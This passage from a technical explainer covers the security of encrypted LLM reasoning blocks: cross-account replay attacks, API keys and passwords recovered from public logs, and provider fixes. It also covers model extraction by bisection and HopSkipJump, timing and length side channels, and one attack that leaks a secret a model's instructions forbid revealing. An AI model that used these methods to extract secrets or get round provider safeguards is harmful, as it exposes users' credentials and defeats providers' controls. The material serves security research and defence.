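| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from one another and from all the earlier models tested |
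| Google | Any model tested |

The researchers also recovered the hidden text of blocks from all three providers.

The researchers then looked at conversations that developers had posted on public websites, often without knowing what the encrypted blocks contained. They recovered the text of 315,320 blocks from 6,708 conversations. The blocks from real users' conversations, as opposed to benchmark tests, contained 62 API keys, which let a program log in to a service, and 33 passwords. Of 704 private items in those blocks, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible text, in some cases perhaps because the user had deleted them before posting. Asking the model to remove secrets from a conversation could itself leak them, because the model listed them in its hidden reasoning as it did so. These counts are approximate because the researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text and used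 a language model to do the sorting.

Panfilov and colleagues, like Green, inferred a single global key from the way blocks behaved. No provider had published a detailed description of its mechanism by July 2026. The tests would have come out the same if each customer had a separate key but the server used whichever key the block's header specified, without checking that the sender was that customer. Separate keys help only if the server chooses the key based on the logged-in account.

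### Why the integrity check passed

A replayed block is the encrypted equivalent of Ana's "grant" from March. Checking the tag confirms that the server produced the block and that nobody has altered it, but not who is sending it or which conversation it belongs to.

A server with a global key uses it to decrypt every user's blocks. If the client supplies the nonce, associated data and ciphertext together, a block copied from another user will still decrypt. To prevent this, the provider can include the user's account number in the associated data when it encrypts a block. When it decrypts the block, it must rebuild the associated data with the account number from the current login, not one read from the block. If Ben submits Ana's block, the associated data will then differ and decryption will fail.

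Key commitment doesn't help here. An attacker must know both keys to make a ciphertext that decrypts under either one, and only the provider has them.

### Comparing the remedies

Panfilov and colleagues discuss several remedies, and each one removes something that honest customers use.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the block to the user | Use by another account | Colleagues can't continue one another's work unless the provider links their accounts |
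| Bind it to the conversation and the previous block | Moving a single block elsewhere | Harder to shorten a conversation or split it in two |
| Bind it to the model | Use by a model with weaker safeguards | The customer can't switch to a cheaper model and keep the reasoning |
| Bind it to all the preceding text | Use under different instructions | Any edit to earlier text makes later blocks invalid |
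| Store the reasoning on the server | Customers holding the ciphertext at all | Storage, databases and a more complex API |
| Delete the reasoning after each turn | Any later use | The model has to work things out again |

Binding each block to the user is the simplest option because the server has already identified the user at login and needs no extra storage. It doesn't prevent users from replaying their own blocks.

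To bind a block to its conversation, Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain. If rₙ is the reasoning in block n, the associated data of the next block is

aₙ₊₁ = hash(user ‖ session ‖ hash(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁),

where the salts are extra strings that go into the hash. The server needs the text of each block to check the next, so somebody who wants to replay block 9 must also send blocks 1 to 8. The researchers concede that an attacker can still replay a whole conversation in order. The chain makes him collect all of it, where previously one block was enough.

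A strict chain interferes with *compaction*, which means dropping or summarising old parts of a conversation that has become too long. If the customer drops block 4, the server can't check block 5. The proposed solution is a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing the blocks in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. With eight blocks, the server can check any one of them against the root using three other hashes, so a customer can delete some blocks and still prove that the rest are genuine and in order. The provider has to store the root, but with a common hash function this takes 32 bytes per conversation, however long the reasoning is.

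The proposal also forbids the server from accepting the same block twice. I doubt this can work as written. In an ordinary conversation, the customer's program resends the old blocks with each request, so the server would reject an honest customer's first block the second time it came back. The server would also need a list of every block it had accepted, and avoiding such records was one reason for giving the blocks to customers.

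Storing the reasoning on the server solves the problem of portable ciphertexts most directly. The customer gets a random identifier, and the server looks up the reasoning when the customer sends the identifier back. The server must still check that the identifier belongs to that customer. For customers who want the provider to keep nothing, the alternative is to delete the reasoning after each turn.

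All the remedies that preserve reasoning still leave it unencrypted wherever the model runs, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning is at best "semi-hidden", and that providers also have to train models to refuse to disclose it.

### Blocks that are already public

Binding new blocks to a user and conversation doesn't protect old blocks, which record neither. Because the keys are outside the model, the provider can retire every old key and refuse any block made with one, without retraining the model. The old blocks in public archives then become useless to anyone but the provider.

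This disrupts customers with paused work, since their old blocks stop working too. Panfilov and colleagues suggest accepting both formats for a limited period, during which customers who prove that a conversation was theirs can have its old blocks reissued. But strangers can keep using the public blocks until that period ends. And if the old blocks don't identify their owner, the provider needs another record of who had the conversation, and it won't have one for customers who asked it not to keep records.

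Customers can protect themselves by removing the encrypted blocks before they publish a conversation. They can't redact only the sensitive parts of a block, because they can't read it.

### What the providers did

Green reported his findings through both companies' bug bounty programmes. OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce them, and he says the scripts he then sent came too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in the replays, but that it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called that a fine decision but still advised both companies to improve their key management so that a block from one session or account would not work in another.

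The second report had more effect. All three providers acknowledged it, and Panfilov and colleagues say their attacks no longer worked by August 2026. The Indian Express, in *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had begun building "short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors". In a summary published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues say the providers had largely fixed the problem by tightening their checks, for example by hashing session information into the block. The failed attacks show that something changed, but other attacks might still work.

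Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, as it stood in December 2026, describes a later, more permanent change with two checks. The server compares the instructions, tools and messages before a block with those present when the model wrote it. On some models, it also prevents one account from using another's blocks.

| Models | Preceding text must match | Only the account that created the block, or a linked one, can use it |
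|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | For all accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | For accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | For accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

The attacks had already stopped in August, so some earlier measure must have stopped them. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there, often through thousands of fake accounts. A distiller with older accounts can therefore still edit the text before a block on four of the six models, although other defences may catch them. The account check is meant to protect private information in leaked conversations and to prevent a distiller whose account Anthropic has closed from using the same blocks on another account.

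Anthropic's developer documentation for *preserved thinking* shows how binding blocks to the preceding text restricts developers in practice. They can add a message at the end or change the maximum length of the answer, but correcting an earlier message invalidates every later block. A program that puts the current time in its standing instructions invalidates all its blocks with every request. For an image given by URL, the server checks the image itself, so the URL can change as long as the image stays the same.

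Each block also records the one before it. A customer can delete blocks from the start of a conversation, but deleting one from the middle invalidates every block after it. This is stricter than the Merkle tree, which would let the customer delete any block.

Programs that compact their own conversations need the most adjustment. Many summarise the older messages and keep the recent ones word for word, along with their blocks. Those blocks now fail the check, because the model wrote them when the older messages were still there. The program can discard all the old blocks and start again from the summary, or let Anthropic's server do the compaction. Compaction on the server passes because the check is applied to the conversation as the customer sent it.

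If the preceding text doesn't match, the server returns an error by default, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the affected blocks. If the account or model doesn't match, the server drops the blocks and continues. The model then answers without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that it can generate much more text as a result, which customers pay for.

### Letting the customer check the provider

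All these bindings protect the provider from its customers. The customer may also want to know that the provider hasn't switched models or altered the hidden reasoning between turns. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) uses a similar chain for that purpose. After each turn i, the provider publishes an *anchor*:

Sᵢ = hash(version, model, session, i, Sᵢ₋₁, hash(input), hash(output), hash(history), rᵢ).

The full formula also includes a fixed label that keeps these hashes separate from others in the system. The random value rᵢ prevents the customer from testing guesses about the hidden reasoning against the anchor. At the next turn, the provider must prove that the history it gives the model is the one that produced the previous anchor, with the right session and turn number. The customer checks one proof per turn and confirms that each anchor leads to the next, which establishes that the whole conversation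 is consistent. She must keep the latest anchor she has checked, because otherwise the provider could return to an earlier point or continue the conversation in two different versions without her noticing.

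## What protected outputs reveal about the decision boundary

A provider controls who can use each encrypted message by binding it to an account and a conversation. An authorised customer can still read the answer and send another question. How much the answers reveal about the lender's decision boundary depends on whether the person looking is an *observer*, who sees the encrypted traffic but has no key, or a *client*, who has permission to read the answers.

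Suppose the lender encrypts every label with a fresh nonce and pads all labels to five characters. If the cipher is sound, an observer can't tell an encrypted "grant" from an encrypted "deny". If the lender approves 85% of applications, the observer's best guess about Ana is "grant", which is right 85% of the time. Seeing her ciphertext, or collecting a million others, doesn't improve that guess.

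Encrypting the labels does not stop a client from learning about the decision boundary, because the client pays to read them. With two classes, each label gives the client at most one bit of information, but ten well-chosen queries can single out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible boundaries.

### Finding the boundary from matching ciphertexts

Some attackers can submit inputs but can't read the answers. For example, a broker files loan applications for his customers, and the lender sends each encrypted decision through the broker's system to the branch office, which has the key. If the encryption is sound, the broker learns nothing from the ciphertexts. But if the same label always produces the same ciphertext, because the lender chose a deterministic scheme or its software reuses a nonce, the broker can tell which applications received the same label.

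The broker files Ana's application (6, 2) and Ben's (5, 3) and gets two different ciphertexts, so the boundary must pass between them. The applications on the line from Ben to Ana are (5 + t, 3 − t), for t from 0 to 1. The broker files the one halfway along, checks whether its ciphertext matches Ana's or Ben's, and keeps the half whose two ends have different ciphertexts. The broker then repeats this on the remaining half, a method called *bisection*.

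| Query | t | Ciphertext matches | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Ben's | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Ana's | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Ana's | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Ben's | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | Ben's | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Ana's | 0.5938 and 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | Ana's | 0.5938 and 0.6016 |
| 8 | 0.5977 | Ben's | 0.5977 and 0.6016 |
| 9 | 0.5996 | Ben's | 0.5996 and 0.6016 |
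| 10 | 0.6006 | Ana's | 0.5996 and 0.6006 |

After ten queries, the interval is 1/1,024 wide. The true crossing is at t = 0.6, where income is $56,000 and debt is $24,000, and the broker has located it to within a few dollars.

He then needs one more point. He fixes the income at 100,000 dollars and bisects between debts of 50,000 and 60,000, which puts the second crossing at about 53,335 dollars. The line through his two points is

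debt = 0.66674 × income − 1.33391,

in units of 10,000 dollars, and the lender's actual boundary is debt = 0.66667 × income − 1.33333. For someone with Ben's income, the broker's line gives a debt limit of 19,998 dollars, two dollars too low. He has filed 24 applications, counting the four end points, and hasn't decrypted anything. He doesn't yet know which side of the line means "grant", but he can guess that it is the side with high incomes and no debt.

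The two points are far apart, which helps. If they had been only 1,000 dollars apart, errors of the same size could have tilted the line enough to misplace the limit by several hundred dollars for applicants 50,000 dollars away.

### More features

With d features, the boundary of a linear model is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. This equation has d + 1 unknowns, but labels don't reveal the overall scale, so the attacker can set b to 1 (if it isn't zero) and solve for the other d. Each boundary point p gives him one linear equation, w·p = −1, so he needs d points that don't happen to repeat one another's information. Narrowing a unit interval to a width ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, so the total is about

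d × log₂(1/ε),

plus the end points. At ten queries per point, that is 200 queries for 20 features and 30,720 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

Lowd and Meek introduced this use of line searches in *Adversarial Learning*, where they studied how much a spammer must learn about a filter to get past it. They found efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and tested them on spam data. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) reports experiments with newer algorithms that also use only the sign of the model's score. These algorithms recovered linear models with few queries, but failed when the service randomised its answers in a way designed to stop them. Bisection is vulnerable to randomised answers because one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half.

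Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider a learner who wants to find a straight boundary in two dimensions. His error falls exponentially with the number of labels if he can make up his own inputs, but only as some power of that number if he has to pick them from a given pool. Suppose the error for the pool falls as 1/n. Halving it then takes twice as many labels, while a bisecting attacker needs only one more query for each boundary point he is locating. So an employee who sees other people's applications and decisions will learn the boundary much more slowly than Ben would by submitting invented applications.

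### Curved boundaries

The decision boundary of most classifiers bends. In a network of ReLU units, it consists of many flat pieces joined at angles. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), which recovers a network's weights from the shape of that boundary, explains that the units divide the input space into cells. The boundary is flat inside each cell and usually changes direction where it crosses into the next. Boundary points from different cells therefore don't lie on a common plane, and solving one set of equations for all of them gives a plane that fits none of the pieces.

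An attacker who only wants to fool the model doesn't need all the pieces. He needs the direction of the boundary where he is standing, and must measure it again each time he moves. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, do this with labels alone. The attacker has a picture that the model labels correctly and another that it already assigns to a different class, and he repeats three steps:

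1. He bisects between the two pictures until he reaches the boundary.
2. He makes many tiny random changes to the boundary picture and asks for the label of each result. He averages the changes, counting those that land on the wrong-class side as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary.
3. He moves in that direction, further into the wrong class, and bisects back towards the original picture. The new boundary point is usually closer to it.

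Four small changes to the boundary point (5.6, 2.4) illustrate step 2 on the loan model. More income or less debt gives "grant", and less income or more debt gives "deny". Adding the changes that give "grant" and subtracting those that give "deny" gives a direction of (1, −1). The true direction is (2, −3), about 11 degrees away, and averaging over many random directions would remove this error.

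The random changes must be small enough to stay on one flat piece. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers with randomized answers, the original attack uses changes whose length is the current distance to the target picture divided by d. It bisects down to d^(−3/2) of that distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is one part in 170,000, which takes about 18 queries.

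Measuring directions takes far more queries than finding the boundary. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) counted the queries that such attacks made against an ordinary ImageNet network. The version of HopSkipJump that limits the straight-line distance between pictures spent 7% of its queries on finding the boundary by bisection and 93% on finding the direction. It took a median of 1,752 queries to reach the researchers' target distance. The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

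### Renaming the labels

The broker's two ciphertexts were in effect new names for "grant" and "deny". Like the secret codes "K7" and "Q2", they leave the boundary where it was. If f is the model and π is a renaming that never gives two labels the same code, then for any inputs x and y,

π(f(x)) = π(f(y)) exactly when f(x) = f(y).

Bisection and HopSkipJump only compare answers, so they run unchanged.

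The secret renaming is also easy to find. Ten labels can be renamed in 3,628,800 ways, but a client who sends one clear picture from each of nine classes will normally learn nine of the codes and can work out the tenth by elimination.

The lender could mix the input into the code, sending PRF(key, input ‖ label) instead of a fixed name. Codes for different applications would no longer match, so the broker could not bisect. But nobody could read the decision without the key, and a client who has the key could bisect on the recovered labels.

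### Searching through a secret input transformation

Unlike a renaming, a keyed input transformation P changes what the model f learns. But the key k is the same for every query, so a client who sends x and receives f(P(x, k)) is still querying a single fixed function. He can search for that function's decision boundary without knowing what P and f each do.

For a linear model we can write down what he finds. If P rearranges the features with a permutation matrix Q, the score is

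w·(Qx) + b = (Qᵀw)·x + b.

The client can use points on the decision boundary to recover Qᵀw, which combines the secret key Q with the model's weights w to give the weights that apply to his own unscrambled input. For example, if the lender secretly swaps income and debt and trains a model with weights (−3, 2) on the swapped figures, the client recovers (2, −3), the same weights he would recover if there were no key. He can't separate Q from w, but he has no use for either one alone.

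Preprocessing can also slow an attacker down by discarding information. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that putting a single ordinary step, such as cropping or resizing, in front of a classifier made the best query attacks up to seven times less effective. Most such steps discard information. If the service shrinks a photograph, many different photographs become identical to the model, and the attacker wastes queries on changes that the shrinking removes. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the step can avoid this waste. A pixel shuffle shouldn't slow an attacker even before he learns of it, because it discards nothing.

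AprilPyone and Kiya's 2020 tests left out the client who queries the live service, but Kiya's group has since included one. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) shuffled pixels within 16-by-16 blocks and attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. The table compares Square Attack, which sends altered images to the protected model and uses its outputs to improve them, with a gradient attack by someone without the key.

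| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Gradient attack without the key (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One secret key | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Four models with their own keys, averaged | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 |
| The same four, averaging three or four at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

The keyed model did no better than the unkeyed model against Square Attack. Square Attack uses the model's scores, so a service that returns only labels would force the attacker to use something like HopSkipJump and probably to send more queries. Withholding the scores would help an unkeyed model just as much.

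The last two rows have the same number of secret keys, so the jump from 1.54% to 76.50% must come from the random selection. With four models there are only five ways to pick three or four of them. An attacker could send each picture several times and average the scores, and I would want to see that attack tested before relying on the 76.50%.

### Refusals and abstentions

A service may penalize a client for receiving certain answers. A social network that filters indecent pictures may suspend an account after a few rejected uploads, and a lender could do the same to someone who collects denials. In the broker's search, five of the ten applications were denied. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in published attacks, at least half of the queries landed in the class the attacker was trying to avoid, and in one attack 84% did.

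The attacker can reduce denials by making more queries. Starting from Ana's end of the line, he moves towards Ben in steps of 1/32 until he gets a denial, goes back one step, and moves on in steps of 1/1,024. This finds the boundary as precisely as before with at most two denials and 62 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues built attacks on this principle and evaded a commercial detector of indecent images with 2.2 times fewer rejected queries than the standard version. The number of extra queries depends on the attack. Their version of HopSkipJump reduced rejections by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries. Penalties for rejected queries can therefore force the attacker to make considerably more queries overall, provided he can't easily open new accounts.

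The client can see when the model abstains. With the hidden output codes of Shi and colleagues, the model may abstain in a band between "cat" and "frog", and the client can find either edge of that band by bisection. Their main claims exclude attackers who choose each query based on the last answer, and they noted that boundary attacks needed at least 10,000 such queries. That was a fair description in 2019, but in 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 328 queries for an attack called RayS, against an ordinary network without the hidden codes.

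### Actions, length and time

The client can learn the decision without receiving a message if he can see what happens next. The social network never sends a label, but the uploader sees whether his picture appears. Ben sees whether the branch pays him. If the loan was for a tractor, his neighbours can learn the decision without the ciphertext when they see a tractor in the yard.

Observers on the network can also measure the size and timing of messages. The lender can pad "grant" and "deny" to the same length, but padding is harder if a language model writes the decision with an explanation. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, found that language models tend to give longer explanations for some classes than for others. A model writes one token at a time at a nearly constant speed, so the response time reveals roughly how many tokens it wrote.

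The attacker first uses the service as an ordinary customer. He sends 200 inputs, 100 from each of two classes, and fits a threshold for the number of tokens in the answer, adjusted for the length of the input. He then watches someone else's encrypted traffic and guesses one class if the answer has more tokens than the threshold and the other if it has fewer.

On 12 classification tasks with Google's open model Gemma2-9B, the attack identified the class correctly 63% to 67% of the time on average when the instructions contained examples with equally long explanations for both classes. Random guessing would be right half the time, and on one task the attack did no better than that. When the examples exaggerated the model's own tendency, the attack's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack reached 86.9% on five of the tasks with such examples, and 74.7%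 when the attacker had only the response time over the internet. Both models date from 2024 and others may behave differently, but the attack requires only that one class gets longer answers.

An attacker who can submit inputs but not read the answers could use such a signal to find the decision boundary by bisection. Suppose each guess about an answer is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent. An attacker who submits 15 slightly different applications at each step and takes the majority guess would get all ten steps of a search right about 84% of the time, using 150 queries. In practice it would be harder, since explanations may become less distinctive near the boundary.

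The lender can hide the length and timing of its decisions from observers by padding them all to the same size and sending them all at five o'clock. Customers would have to wait, and Ben could still read his own decision.

Green, who had replayed encrypted reasoning across accounts, also used the length of the encrypted reasoning and the response time to extract a secret directly. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes an application whose instructions contain a secret and forbid the model to reveal it. The user asks the model to look at one bit of the secret while reasoning, do a short calculation if it is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and give the same visible answer either way. The model does not state the secret, but a 1 produces a longer encrypted block, a higher token count on the bill and a slower response.

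Green tested this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit. He published the 80 results as charts, without an error rate, and called the test absurd because the long calculation was a checksum nobody needed. Response times gave a signal very similar to that from block lengths, so the trick should also work through a chat window where the user never sees an encrypted block. He failed to extract the providers' hidden instructions, apparently because the interfaces he used had none.

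If a lender wrote a rule like a minimum income into such instructions, an applicant could ask whether the minimum is above 50,000 dollars, then above 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until they found it. Green doesn't think better encryption would help. The model would have to refuse before it starts reasoning about the secret, and deciding whether to refuse often takes reasoning too.

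### Keyed bins for an agent's actions

A label is useful to an attacker partly because he can use it to infer the labels of similar inputs. If the lender denies Ben, it will almost certainly deny someone with a few dollars more debt. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this similarity helps a forger in a system that uses a secret key.

Their system marks the behaviour of AI agents, language models that act by calling tools such as a search engine. The owner wants to be able to show later that a sequence of actions came from its agent, even if someone has reworded the names of the tools. It works as follows:

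1. An encoder, which is public, turns the description of an action into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The owner's secret key determines r planes through the space of these lists. The sides on which an action falls form a string of r bits, its *bin*.
3. A keyed hash of the bin gives one further bit, which makes the action "green" or not.
4. The agent prefers green actions. The detector, which has the key, checks whether a sequence contains more of them than chance would explain.

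A forger wants to assemble a new sequence of actions that passes as the owner's. When the system used public groups of similar actions instead of secret bins, he succeeded every time after observing a single marked sequence. With eight secret planes, he succeeded about 21% of the time, though this rate ranged from 19% to 59% depending on the encoder and the set of tasks. About 3% of sequences pass by accident.

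The security proof covers a new action only if it falls in a bin the forger hasn't seen. He then can't predict the green bit noticeably better than chance unless he guesses the key. But eight planes make at most 256 bins, and about 98% of new actions fell in bins the forger had already seen, so the proof didn't cover them. For these actions, the forger looks up the most similar action he has seen and assumes the new one has the same bit. Ji and colleagues didn't keep the script that produced the 98% figure, but a separate series of tests gave between 94% and 99%.

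More planes make smaller bins. With 64 planes, at most 0.9% of new actions fell in an observed bin, and in the best case forgery succeeded 1.2% of the time, no more often than accidental passes. In the worst case the success rate was 9.2%, or 5.5% when the researchers repeated the test with more random seeds. A forger can also string together steps copied from the owner's agent, which requires no prediction. This replay attack succeeded 76% to 98% of the time across five models because the copied steps carry genuine marks.

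Small bins make it harder for the system to recognise a reworded action, which is its purpose. If the lists of numbers representing two descriptions point 10 degrees apart, a random plane separates them with probability 10/180. The two descriptions would share a bin 63% of the time with eight planes, but only 2.6% of the time with 64. The paper's main tests of rewording used 100 groups of similar tools, so they don't show how well the 64-plane bins would work.

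## Extracting a model from its decisions, and keyed defences against it

A client can copy the lender's linear model from a few points on its decision boundary. A neural network is harder to copy because its boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, but the client can use these bends to recover the weights.

### A network as a kind of cipher

Carlini and colleagues called extraction a cryptanalytic problem in 2020 partly because networks and block ciphers have a similar structure. Each round of a block cipher mixes in secret key material and applies a public nonlinear table, much as each layer of a ReLU network multiplies by secret weights and applies the public ReLU function. Cryptanalysts attack ciphers by encrypting two messages that differ slightly and following the difference through the rounds. Carlini and colleagues did this with a network's inputs and recovered its layers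 one by one.

The attack works better on networks than on ciphers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that cipher designers make sure even a one-bit difference affects many of the nonlinear tables. In a ReLU network, a small enough change almost always stays within one linear piece, so every layer acts on it linearly.

### Reading weights from second differences

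Suppose the lender replaces its linear model with a network that has two hidden neurons and returns the score

F(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3).

An attacker first looks for a point where a neuron is about to switch on. He moves along a straight line through the inputs, measures the slope of the score at both ends, and keeps halving any stretch where the slopes differ. Suppose he finds the point (5, 2), where the first neuron's input is exactly zero and the score is −4. He then takes steps of 0.1 in both directions and computes second differences, which also cancel a reused mask.

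| Direction of the step | Score after the step forward | Score after the step back | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, (0.1, 0) | −3.5 | −3.9 | 0.6 |
| Debt, (0, 0.1) | −4.1 | −2.7 | 1.2 |
| Both, (0.1, 0.1) | −4.2 | −3.2 | 0.6 |

The second neuron stays on throughout, so its contribution is linear and cancels. This leaves the absolute value of the first neuron's input weight, multiplied by its output weight of 3 and by the step. The first two rows therefore show that the weight on debt is twice the size of the weight on income. If the two weights had the same sign, the third row would show the sum of their effects, 1.8. It shows the difference, 0.6, so the signs are opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −2). The neuron's input is zero at (5, 2), so its offset on the same scale is −(5 − 4) = −1.

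The attacker can make up for the missing scale in the output weight, but he still needs to know whether the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) or ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1). Both switch along the same line and produce the same second differences. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, swapping one for the other changes the score only by a linear term, which second differences remove.

To find the sign, he uses a step that affects only this neuron. After finding the second neuron's weights in the same way, he knows that the second neuron depends on x₁ + x₂, so he moves by (0.1, −0.1), which leaves that sum unchanged. The score rises from −4 to −2.2, but it stays at −4 if he moves by (−0.1, 0.1) instead. This neuron is therefore active on the side with more income and less debt.

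This only works if the attacker can move one neuron while holding the others still, which is generally impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs. In that case, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. This takes few extra queries, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to compute. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a faster method, which compares how quickly the output changes on either side of the point where a neuron switches on. The output tends to change faster on the side where the neuron is active.

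Once the attacker knows the first layer, he can compute its output himself and treat the rest as a smaller network. But at any one input, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and he can't learn the weights that follow them, so he has to combine partial results from several points. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to ruin the extraction of the third, so Carlini and colleagues refined each layer before going on to the next. With about 370,000 queries, they copied a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, and the copy's output was never off by more than 2⁻⁴⁰.

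### Bends in the decision boundary

A service that returns only labels hides the scores, so the attacker can't compute a slope. For several years, researchers considered this a defence against functionally equivalent extraction. But the attacker can still find the decision boundary by bisection and follow it until it bends at a surface where some neuron switches. In a 2024 paper, Carlini, Shamir and colleagues call a point on both the boundary and such a surface a *dual point*.

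With two inputs, the boundary is a line with corners. Suppose the attacker follows it and finds corners at (5, 2) and (9, 4), both caused by the same neuron. The line through these corners is x₁ − 2x₂ = 1, so he again recovers the weights (1, −2) without seeing any scores.

The method for d inputs is as follows:

1. Find a boundary point by bisection, and a second one nearby. The line between them runs along the flat piece.
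2. Continue along that line until the points are no longer on the boundary. The boundary has bent, and the bend is a dual point.
3. Measure the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend, using more bisections.
4. Work out where the two flat pieces meet. This is a flat set of d − 2 dimensions inside the neuron's switching surface, which has d − 1.
5. Find another bend caused by the same neuron. Together, the two sets determine the whole surface, and the direction at right angles to it gives the weights up to scale and sign.

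Step 5 requires the attacker to know which bends come from the same neuron. In three dimensions, each bend gives him a line, and two lines from the same neuron lie in a common plane, which unrelated lines almost never do. The same test works in higher dimensions, but he may have to compare an enormous number of pairs.

To find the neuron's sign, Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measure the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That bend tends to come sooner on the side where the neuron is active, because the values of later neurons change faster there, about 1.2 times as fast in their tests. This signal is weak, so they take a vote over hundreds of dual points, or about a thousand for the harder layers.

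### From four neurons to 832

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the first attack that in theory recovers a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. The attack works only on models with two classes. For n neurons, k hidden layers, d inputs and precision ε, the number of queries grows as d·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε) and the computing time as n·2^(n²+n+k). The time formula gives about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers and more than 2⁴²⁰ for 20 neurons.

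The experiments took several hours on a single processor core. Chen and colleagues report network sizes of up to 10⁵ parameters, but Carlini and colleagues note that the networks had at most four hidden neurons, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of neurons.

The later attack by Carlini and colleagues handles any number of classes, and they argue that the number of queries it needs and its computing time grow polynomially. They tested it on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Finding the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors. Finding the signs took another 8.5 hours, and all of them were correct.

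These times exclude sorting the dual points by neuron, which the researchers estimated would take weeks if done naively. They also computed the boundary's directions from the model's own weights, whereas a real attacker would need many more queries to find them. When they attacked a layer, they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. The experiment supports each step of the method, but an outsider could not have carried out the attack as they ran it.

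### Neurons that never switch off

The claim that the attack is polynomial assumes that the attacker can make every neuron switch. Ito and colleagues questioned this in 2025 by training networks with 20 layers of mostly 256 neurons on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then feeding them random inputs. In deeper layers, the most one-sided neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the probability of seeing them switch fell exponentially with depth. The number of dual points the attack found for a neuron was proportional to that probability, so a neuron that switches a thousand times less often than another takes about a thousand times as many queries to find.

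An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer, so an attacker who leaves it out gets the next layer's weights wrong. Ito and colleagues found that collecting more dual points reduces this error, but only up to a limit.

They also propose a solution called *cross-layer extraction*. A ReLU that is on passes its input through unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer into one linear step. The attacker can recover this combined step from the bends caused by the next layer's neurons, which are easier to find. The copy gives the same answers as the original except on the extremely rare inputs that switch off a neuron treated as always on.

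The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the attacker has to achieve. Recovering every weight in a deep network can take exponentially many queries, and is impossible if a neuron never switches, but it may still be feasible to recover a network that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. The evidence for exponential growth comes from plain 20-layer networks on two simple image datasets, so it may not carry over to architectures designed to keep signals flowing through many layers.

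### The 2026 improvements

Two papers from 2026 deal with the steps that the 832-neuron experiment skipped or simplified.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to sort dual points. For every pair of points, the older test examines about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. The new method computes one approximate weight vector for each point and checks whether two of these vectors are nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 points took about one minute instead of an estimated 847 hours.

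They then attacked a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only labels. They recovered the weights of the first two layers up to sign, and those of 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. The first layer took three minutes and 21 million queries, while the third took 6.6 hours and almost 5 billion queries.

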